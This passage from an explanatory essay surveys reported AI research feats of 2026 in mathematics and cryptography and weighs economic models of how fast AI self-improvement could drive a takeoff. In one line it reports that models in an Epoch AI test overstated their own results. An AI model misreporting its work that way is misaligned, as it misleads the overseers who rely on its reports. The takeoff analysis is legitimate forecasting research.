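By these figures, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction had not yet failed, although the best AI was close to the professionals. The post then estimates how high AI could score. If AI surpasses the best people by as much as prediction markets surpassed simple statistical models in a 2010 study, it would reach 56. A lead comparable to the best team's lead over other professionals would take it to 65, and a lead like that of chess programs over grandmasters would take it to about 85.

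These scores correspond to fairly small differences in the forecasts themselves. If a prediction market gave a 50% chance to an event that later happened, the three hypothetical AIs would on average have given it 54%, 56% and 62%. The post's author still thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters, and would value an improvement of even a few percentage points. But the estimates give some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, because an AI could forecast better than everyone else and still be wrong very often.

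However, forecasting is a poor guide to most of science, because elections depend partly on unforeseeable accidents, while scientists can choose questions that have stable answers. Chance didn't keep mathematicians from finding the Jacobian counterexample, so they were clearly not performing near the limit. The argument applies better to subjects like economics, where chance events and a shortage of good data restrict what anyone can learn.

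Narayanan and Kapoor have since put more weight on limits outside the AI. In slides for a talk, Narayanan distinguishes limits on computing, limits on knowledge, and limits intrinsic to a task, and says that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing. A later guide on AI as Normal Technology, the website named after their essay, argues that an AI cannot remove external limits on its power by improving itself. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan, and three colleagues accepted in *AI as Normal Technology* that evidence was mounting that AI agents could work alone on some tasks for very long periods.

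External limits are a better argument against a fast takeoff than a lack of room above human performance. A drug trial takes years however clever its designer is, and a company may need years to change how it works. But these limits restrict how quickly an AI could use its abilities, whether or not those abilities were far beyond human ones.

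## What AI systems have done in research up to late 2026

AI systems have settled questions that human researchers had failed to answer for decades, but a new result does not always come from a new way of thinking. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combining means putting familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as Swanson did with fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. Exploring means looking for unnoticed possibilities within an accepted set of rules, such as those of chess or a musical style. Transforming means changing one of the rules, which makes new ideas possible. For example, geometers assumed for about two thousand years that exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point outside it. In the nineteenth century, a few dropped this assumption and found new geometries, which Einstein later needed for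 general relativity.

The boundaries are blurred because what counts as a rule is often debatable. People have done all three, so an AI that transformed a field would only match the best humans in this respect. An AI that could combine and explore but never transform would lack an ability people have.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give *n* − 1 pairs. Erdős showed that a suitably scaled square grid gives at least

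$$
n^{1 + c/\log\log n}
$$

pairs, where *c* is a fixed positive number. The exponent gets closer and closer to 1 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that this is true of every arrangement, so that no exponent fixed above 1 is possible for ever larger sets of points.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The model found the proof in a single attempt, with no human help beyond the problem statement. Nine mathematicians then checked, simplified and commented on the proof (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*).

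Erdős's grid works because of the way some prime numbers factor. The point (*a*, *b*) can be written as the number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. The prime 5 factors into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and dividing the first factor by the second gives 3/5 + (4/5)*i*, which is exactly one unit from zero. Moving any point 3/5 across and 4/5 up therefore shifts it by one unit. The prime 13 gives another such shift, 5/13 across and 12/13 up, and using more primes that factor this way gives more shifts.

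The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. In a larger system, where each number has more coordinates, one prime can split into many more factors and so provide many more shifts. The points form a regular pattern in a many-dimensional space, and the last step projects them onto the plane. The construction needs an infinite sequence of suitable number systems, which mathematicians had known how to build since the 1960s.

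The improvement is tiny. In the simplified proof, the exponent is about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so the number of points would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before the bound reached twice that number. But the conjecture was about what happens as the number of points grows without limit, so any fixed improvement in the exponent refutes it.

Most of the ingredients already existed. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, says a human would have needed to spend a long time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a conjecture that most experts believed, think other number systems were worth the effort, and know the relevant number theory. Few people met all these conditions. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample of this general type, but using ever larger number systems seemed to him a "very scary dynamic" that often fails. Will Sawin notes that the most natural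 generalisation of Erdős's grid gives the same bound in every number system, so it doesn't suggest that larger ones would help.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes the experts who wrote the remarks could have found a counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together a month earlier and they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's proof. Nobody had a reason to assemble that group. If Wood is right, people already had the necessary abilities, and the model was ahead in practice because it combined wide knowledge with what Bloom calls "superhuman levels of patience".

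Arul Shankar gives the model more credit, calling the proof very "human" but extremely ingenious, and thinks it shows that AI models can have original ideas and carry them out. This does not contradict Wood's view, since a combination of known ideas can be ingenious. On Boden's scale, the proof joins two distant fields and explores a generalisation of an old construction. It changes how people look for such constructions, but Bloom notes that it introduces no powerful new geometric tools.

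W. T. Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the best known construction, and to try number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes bounded. An expert might need a few more, but Gowers suspects the full set would be fairly short. The proof that settled Erdős's related problem about distinct distances would probably need much longer hints, because it relied on several surprising ideas.

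Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, while a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things. Still, he expected any remaining human advantage to be "quantitative rather than qualitative", and predicted that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked.

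### Wide searches with human techniques

In other cases it is easier to see what people contributed. An elliptic curve has an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. If two points on the curve have fractions as coordinates, the line through them usually meets the curve at a third point whose coordinates are also fractions. The curve's rank is, roughly, the number of independent points needed to generate all the others of this kind. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

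The record rank stood at 28 from 2006 until 2024, when Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve with a rank of at least 29. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The searches used a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. This is exploration in Boden's sense, and AI contributed by doing far more of it.

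Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also searches widely. It uses a language model to propose programs, scores them automatically and builds on the best. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, thought an expert who worked on any one of these problems for a while might have got the same result, but no single expert would have worked on all 67.

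The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a case in which the equations break down (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). The agents used an approach called forcing, which Scientific American credits to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In November, two mathematicians working with AI proved that the equations can break down even without an outside force. They used a computer to build an approximate solution and then proved that an exact one lies nearby. Tao (2026) describes this strategy as one of the expected routes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

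These results seem to differ from human research mainly in scale. A mathematician would know how to direct 10,000 assistants who all knew the literature, but could not employ that many.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Anthropic's model Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate of this number is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

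The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean's main mathematical library, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof.

Understanding the proof will take much longer. It has 17 million lines, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates is more Lean code than people have ever written. Reading it at five seconds a line for 2,000 hours a year would take about 12 years. Alpöge also tried to produce a version in ordinary mathematical language, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and was unreadable.

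The proof took more human guidance than many recent AI results. Alpöge and Claude worked on it for months, whereas OpenAI's models produced most of the 377 results the company released in October from a single prompt each, according to Torres's summary, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). Alpöge says he chose the line of attack, which combined two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and Claude then pulled far ahead of him. The mathematician Steven Strogatz called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

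Alpöge says the argument derives from one that Sergei Stepanov used in the 1960s on an easier counterpart of the hypothesis. Stepanov's argument relies on functions that equal zero several times over at the same point, which have no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating this with an extremely long chain of theta lifts, a known operation in number theory. That would be a bold use of existing tools, but other specialists cannot yet judge it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Alpöge's outline does not make sense to experts, one of whom wrote that it "reads like it was written by an insane person".

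Early analysis suggests that the proof's ideas came from a huge range of existing mathematics. Tao thinks it draws on the full power of modern work in the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio similarly said that it uses most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

The neuroscientist Tony Zador says in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof apparently needed no new kind of mathematics, and he compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search with which IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess. But a literal brute-force search could not have found the proof, because with ten possible choices for each line, there would be 10 to the power of 17 million sequences to try. Claude must have been very good at choosing which steps were worth taking, whether or not the steps were new.

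Zador recalls that in March, Terence Tao expected such a problem to require either a new kind of mathematics or a link between previously unconnected fields. In October, Tao thought the problem was beyond current AI, and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Either the proof contains an idea of the sort he expected, which nobody has yet identified, or enough combining and exploring can solve a problem that seemed to need a transformation. If the second is true, a difference of degree could produce results that many people had expected only from a difference in kind.

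It is too early to call the proof an example of a gap in understanding. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł complained that it does not answer "why?" at all, but Alpöge expects it to be massively simplified. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that experts had understood a related AI proof, of a weaker version of the hypothesis.

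The mathematician Kit Yates expects people to look back on the Riemann proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in mathematics. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the proof to Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. The move startled professional players, but it was within the rules of Go and they later learned from it. Mathematicians do not yet know whether they can learn from the Riemann proof in the same way.

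### A limit on computation

Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in theoretical computer science from the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number, the determinant and the permanent. For the table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20-by-20 table, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A shortcut taught to undergraduates gives the determinant in a few thousand steps, but nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent.

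The new proofs establish that, over ordinary numbers, no method that uses only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a table in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the table's size. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that both proofs have Lean versions. Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), calls the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

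Nobody could have settled this by trying many examples, because the theorem rules out every possible method, including those that no one has thought of. It therefore removes part of the comfort that Gowers took from the unit distance result, since AI can evidently find major proofs as well as counterexamples. But a proof of impossibility can also be a clever combination of known ideas, and in early December the two proofs were less than two weeks old, too recent for a settled view of their originality. Systems from two companies both succeeded, which suggests that neither result was luck.

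### The attack on HAWK

Digital signatures let a computer confirm who sent a message. HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

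Each extra bit of key strength roughly doubles an attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits to 64 would reduce the work from about 3 × 10³⁸ steps to about 2 × 10¹⁹. No one had yet put HAWK into use, and its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack.

Comparing the model's 60 hours with the reviewers' two years exaggerates the model's speed, because the reviewers were not working on HAWK full-time. The model was not especially cheap either, since $100,000 would pay a cryptographer for several months or longer. But the reviewers had every reason to look for such an attack and had missed it. The designers' quick response also suggests that the attack was easy to follow once found, so the gap between the model and the reviewers seems to have been in finding the attack rather than in being able to understand it.

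### Research without a known answer

AI has done much worse at conducting whole research projects. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training AI that would match a recent human one they had not seen. They could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a test score from 50 to 70, the models' methods would have raised it to 53 and 50.4.

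Both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models came closer but did not fully solve the task. They already had information about the human method, so it is hard to say how much of their improvement came from better research ability.

The standard was also demanding, because Epoch AI compared the models with a human idea that had worked, and most human attempts to find a better training method presumably fail. A random sample of researchers with the same budget might not have matched that idea either. Still, the models seem to have been far behind the best people at a task that AI companies badly want to automate.

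Kirgis and colleagues ran a broader test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished work, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering on both projects, but the researchers behind the original work rejected both results. Two projects are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that an agent can write the code and run the experiments without producing research that specialists accept.

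In both studies, the AI systems were weak at the less routine parts of research. This fits the view that AI still lacks research taste, although neither study shows that the limit is permanent. The models in Epoch AI's test also misjudged their own results, which makes it harder for them to improve by trial and error.

OpenAI researcher Noam Brown described a similar limit in mathematics after a series of results in August, saying that the company's model Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics", as The Algorithmic Bridge reports. People also usually choose the questions. Alpöge gave Fable the Jacobian conjecture after another mathematician suggested it to him, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. But an AI can sometimes contribute a question. When Anthropic had Claude work on the Riemann hypothesis earlier in 2026, Claude did not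 solve it but produced a different new result as a by-product.

### General relativity from the physics of 1911

Demis Hassabis has proposed a test of whether AI can create a major theory. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

This is a more reasonable test than expecting an AI to reach relativity from the science before Newton, because most of the necessary ideas and evidence were available by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and mathematicians had spent decades developing the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, so the system could check a new theory of gravity against that figure.

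However, a system trained on data up to 1911 could read about the step that Zahavy considers the real jump, Einstein's idea about free fall, which he had in 1907 and published well before the cut-off. The system would still have to treat gravity as the curvature of space and time and find the right equations, which took Einstein four years, with help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. In Boden's terms, that would still be a transformation, because it meant giving up the assumption that spacetime is flat. A 1906 cut-off would test whether an AI could make the earlier jump as well.

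Nobody has yet run an informative version of the test, because the existing models trained only on old texts are too weak. A strong model needs far more text than survives from before 1911, so developers might have to generate extra training material without letting modern ideas into it.

A system that passed would have repeated something a human did. This would be strong evidence against the abstraction barrier and against the view that machines cannot transform a field, but it would not show that AI can have ideas beyond human reach.

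### How much automatic checking explains

A common explanation for this uneven record is that AI excels where a computer can check the answer. Automatic checks give a model fast feedback in training, and during a project they let it discard failed attempts and keep going.

Many of AI's successes in research have come in work that a computer can help check. Lean can check a proof, and a computer can confirm the rank of a proposed elliptic curve. Genewein and colleagues list similar successes in software. One AI project translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and another found and helped fix nearly a thousand weaknesses in the Linux operating system. In both cases, running the code helps show whether the work succeeded.

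Epoch AI's task also had a measurable result, but the models did badly. This may be partly because each attempt was expensive to check. A program that checks a short proof in one second can check 86,400 in a day, while a budget of 5,000 dollars pays for only 100 training experiments at 50 dollars each. When each attempt is expensive, a system that relies on trying many possibilities loses most of its advantage and has to choose its experiments well.

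Easy checking doesn't guarantee new ideas either. The elliptic curve searches produced results that were easy to check, but they relied on a 20-year-old technique. The unit distance model, by contrast, found its proof without a Lean check and wrote it in ordinary mathematical language. Training on other problems with checkable answers may have given the model the necessary skill, which could then extend to fields where checking is harder.

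In the successes, unlike the failures, mathematicians had also usually stated the problem precisely, sometimes decades earlier, and there was a large literature to draw on. Daniel Litt, one of the mathematicians who commented on the unit distance proof, observes that the best independent AI mathematics has come from systems working through long lists of problems and solving some of them. People tend to choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply. If this explains the difference, AI could do well in any field that offers many clear questions and a large written record, even without automatic checks, but would struggle where the main difficulty is deciding what to ask.

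The two explanations are hard to separate because mathematics has both advantages. The record is also biased in favour of AI, since companies announce their successes but seldom list the problems their systems failed to solve. Wood notes that the unit distance result doesn't show how often AI has produced false proofs.

Automatic checking also affects which discoveries people notice. The expert who thought Alpöge's outline sounded insane said the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. If an AI proposed an equally strange but correct theory in economics or biology, specialists might dismiss it, and it would then not appear in any list of AI achievements.

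AI can speed up the checking of human work too. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already spent months on the draft. According to Torres, readers using AI models found problems and reported them to Vakil in about eight hours.

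## What each answer implies for the speed of takeoff

AI companies use their models to help build the next ones, so any advantage that AI has in research also affects how fast AI improves. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expresses the speed of improvement as a ratio:

$$
\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}
$$

*Superintelligence 6*, another part of the reading-group guide, summarises why Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one. A human-level AI would attract money and researchers, which would raise optimization power, the amount of skilled effort that goes into making the AI smarter. Optimization power would rise faster still after the "crossover", the point at which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. Recalcitrance, which is how hard it is to make the AI smarter, might fall at the same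 time, for example because a new human-level AI could quickly read the whole internet.

The guide describes this argument as unconvincing. The equation is true by definition, so it predicts nothing until someone works out how its two parts will change. Developers will probably have already used the internet to get an AI to human level, just as they have used it to train language models, so the internet won't be a new source of improvement afterwards.

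The guide also gives a reason to doubt that crossover must come soon after human level. If Google made its search engine 10% faster and its employees spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the improvement would save them 0.05% of their time, which would hardly speed up the next improvement. Language models already help their makers much more than that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that each of its engineers added about eight times as much code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024, although progress need not have increased by as much.

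### AI systems as extra researchers

In 1995, the economist Charles Jones devised a model of technological progress that gives both parts of Bostrom's ratio a definite form. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how researchers have adapted it to AI. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much work a given set of chips can do. If *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let *E* be the total research effort. Then

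$$
\text{growth rate of } A = k\,E^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}
$$

where *k* is a constant. The number λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work side by side. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate one another's work. The number β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth that the same effort brings to about 71% of what it was.

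Once AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, *E* is proportional to *A*. The formula then makes the growth rate proportional to *A* to the power λ − β, so progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually state this with the ratio *r* = λ/β. If *r* is above 1, the result is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without more hardware.

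If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and each doubling of *A* takes about 7% less time than the last. If β is instead 0.75, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11% more time than the last.

The length of the first doubling depends on how much effort the AIs supply at the start. Genewein and colleagues estimate that AI software now becomes about three times as efficient each year, which is a doubling roughly every seven and a half months. If AIs supply three times as much effort as the researchers they replace, the first doubling takes about four months. If they supply a hundred times as much, it takes about two weeks.

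| | First doubling | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times the effort, *r* = 1.2 | 4 months | 2.5 years | 3.7 years |
| Three times the effort, *r* = 0.8 | 4 months | 5.6 years | 21 years |
| A hundred times the effort, *r* = 1.2 | 2 weeks | 15 weeks | 22 weeks |
| A hundred times the effort, *r* = 0.8 | 2 weeks | 33 weeks | 2.5 years |

Ten doublings would turn 300 human-speed AIs into about 300,000, which could do 300,000 years of expert work in one year. For a takeoff of that size, the effort at the start matters more than whether *r* is above 1. Even a takeoff that is slowing down could be complete in eight months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that shortly after AI can automate AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more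 automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. That would put the world in the lower half of the table.

All the growth in this model comes from running more minds, none of them better than the earlier ones. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and points out that AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent, so the model may underestimate what would happen. A difference of degree alone is therefore compatible with a takeoff lasting a few months or a few decades.

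The formula also assumes that doubling the effort speeds up progress by the same proportion however many researchers there already are. Trammell considers this implausible, because with today's tools a project can use only so many researchers at once. Better tools for dividing and coordinating work would raise that limit. If those tools improve as quickly as the number of AI researchers grows, the forecast is unchanged. If they improve more slowly, progress accelerates less, and in the worst case it speeds up but does not keep accelerating.

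### Estimates of *r*

Research gets harder over time, and Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that its productivity across the US economy had halved about every 13 years. But *r* can stay above 1 even so. When progress is steady, the growth in effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty, and *r* equals the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of effort. The number of researchers behind Moore's law rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in the same period, which gives an *r* of about 5. For the economy as a whole, the estimate by Bloom and colleagues implies an *r* of only about a third.

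AI software seems to lie between these extremes. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares the published estimates, including these:

| Area of research | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (a separate estimate) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
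| Computing needed to run AI on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Eth and Davidson put *r* between 1 and 4. The last row is Tadepalli's own estimate, which assumes that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and AI company staff about 2.4-fold. Almost every range includes 1, so the data cannot show whether progress would speed up or slow down.

Tadepalli's calculation counts only people as research effort. Researchers also use computers for experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the growth in chips drove the progress, the same efficiency figure gives an *r* of about 0.77 instead of 1.07. The estimate of *r* therefore depends on how much of the past progress came from researchers and how much from their computers.

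Cunningham and colleagues examine whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration while people still do much of the work. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their figures, each extra point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive, after the company's models had gained about 16 points. That is about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the staff's estimate is too high.

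The 9% is an average over a period when AI systems went from providing little help to writing large amounts of code, so the latest points may have been worth more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing and the threshold could be close. Their figure is also compatible with an *r* above 1, because *r* describes what happens after AI has taken over all the research.

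### Waiting for experiments

A fixed set of chips can run more AI researchers as software improves, but those researchers also need chips for their experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to wages.

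The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Above 1, a company can largely replace one with the other. At 0, it needs them in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. Whitfill and Wu first estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means AI researchers could replace much of the computing.

Whitfill and Wu then considered that experiments may need to use models nearly as large as the best current ones to be informative, so each useful experiment takes more computing power as models grow. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to about zero. In that case, a million extra AI researchers would achieve almost nothing unless they could also run more experiments.

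Neither estimate is strong evidence. They come from 27 yearly observations of four companies, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing. On that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, which makes the second estimate especially doubtful.

Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This holds if the experiments can stay the same size. But suppose an improvement halves the compute needed for training, and the company uses the freed compute to train a model that is effectively twice as large. A near-frontier experiment then has to be twice as large, and the company can run no more of them than before. The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

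Companies can also buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which better AI raises output, and the extra output pays for more research. In its simulations, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads within six years to a mathematical singularity, where growth becomes infinite. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a rough research note, puts the chance that feedback would keep accelerating progress at about 50% for AI that improves software, 65% for AI that improves chip technology and 80% for AI that produces more chips. By these estimates, the feedback most likely to keep going is also the slowest, because companies have to build factories before they can make the extra chips.

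### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Tasks that still need people could also slow progress. If AI does 90% of the work and research requires every task in a fixed proportion, the remaining 10% limits the speedup to a factor of ten, as in Amdahl's law. Charles Jones calls such tasks weak links.

The limit depends heavily on how far extra work on some tasks can make up for too little work on others. Tadepalli assumes an elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks, which raises the limit in this example from ten times to about 370 times. The human share of the work also shrinks as AI improves. Tadepalli estimates that each time METR's time horizon doubles, AI automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people still did half of the work, three doublings would reduce their share to about 3%.

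In Tadepalli's model, a software intelligence explosion requires AI to take over new tasks fast enough and to become efficient enough at the tasks it already does. When Tadepalli drew values at random from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases. The only obstacle was slow efficiency gains in 37% of cases and slow automation in 7%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not a probability, and the model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training.

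The finding that automation is unlikely to be the obstacle depends on measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. That measure may work well for programming. But an experienced researcher might need only five minutes to choose which of ten experiments to run, and that choice could remain hard for AI long after it can complete projects that take people weeks.

### How research taste changes the forecast

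If experiments are the bottleneck, the quality of AI researchers matters much more than their number. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100 large experiments a year, and five of them lead to an improvement. Adding ten thousand AI researchers would not increase the number of experiments, but researchers who are better at choosing experiments might get improvements from 20 of the 100, which would make progress four times as fast.

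Gains of this type stop at 20 times the original speed, when all 100 experiments succeed. To go further, researchers would need ideas that bring larger improvements, or a way to learn the same amount from smaller experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, a company with the resources for one full-size experiment could instead run 1,000 experiments at a thousandth of the size, if its researchers can predict full-size results from them. An AI that could make the same predictions from experiments a tenth as large could run 10,000. A better mind could therefore ease the limit on experiments, which adding more minds of the same quality could not do.

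A large enough group might make up for some lack of research taste, because extra labour can go into designing and selecting experiments more carefully, as Whitfill and Wu note. Tadepalli doubts that numbers can make up for much. The simplest growth models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, though his own model still lets quantity replace quality within each task.

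*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, represents research taste explicitly. Its takeoff forecast estimates that a superhuman coder, which can do the programming but is not necessarily good at choosing research directions, would make AI progress about five times as fast. The estimate rises to about 25 times for a superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best human researchers at choosing what to work on, and to about 250 times for an AI that is further above the best human researcher than the best is above the median one.

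The AI Futures Model uses a company's programming labour and computing power to calculate how many experiments it can run, then multiplies that number by research taste, the value the company gets from each experiment. The model bases its scale of taste on differences between human researchers and extends it beyond the best of them. If AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, progress can accelerate through better taste alone.

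Nobody has measured how much taste is possible above the human range, so the largest multipliers are extrapolations. The olympiad results suggest that returns to ability continue up to the best humans in mathematics, but AI research might have a lower ceiling. For now, AI's taste looks more like an obstacle than an advantage, since the models' ideas in Epoch AI's experiment fell far short of a good human one.

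Better taste in choosing experiments would still be a difference of degree if people could eventually find the same experiments. But two AI systems that differ from humans only in degree could produce very different takeoffs, depending on whether their advantage was in numbers or in judgement.

### The time between generations

The growth formula treats improvement as continuous, as if each advance immediately helped produce the next. But developers often have to train a new model before they benefit from an advance, and training can take months. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time.

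Growth can become infinite at a definite date only if infinitely many generations occur before that date, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff gave an example in which AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster computers, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The total never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are.

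If no generation can take less than three months, there can be at most eight in two years. If each generation doubled capability, eight would multiply it by 256. If the gains grew, from twofold to fourfold to eightfold and so on, eight generations would multiply it by about 69 billion. Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without becoming infinite, and Ord considers this the default outcome of an intelligence explosion.

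In the table's fastest case, the twentieth doubling takes less than four days. Training new models that quickly would be very difficult, although Forethought points out that more efficient algorithms could shorten training too, and AI systems can make some improvements without training a new model. If generations have a minimum length, more and faster researchers cannot make them any shorter than that, but better ideas could make each generation a larger advance.

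A takeoff within minutes or hours, which Bostrom counts as fast, would need a feedback loop that barely involves training or new experiments. A takeoff over months or years is much easier to defend with the models.

### From AI to AI++

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turns Good's argument about machines that design better machines into a series of steps. He uses AI+ for an AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one that surpasses that human by at least as much as that human surpasses a mouse.

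1. There will be human-level AI.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore there will be AI++.

Chalmers adds that events such as a war or a decision to stop could prevent any of these steps. To support the second premise, he argues that people will probably create human-level AI by a method they can extend, such as programming or machine learning. Ordinary reproduction also creates human-level minds, but it offers no obvious way to keep making them better.

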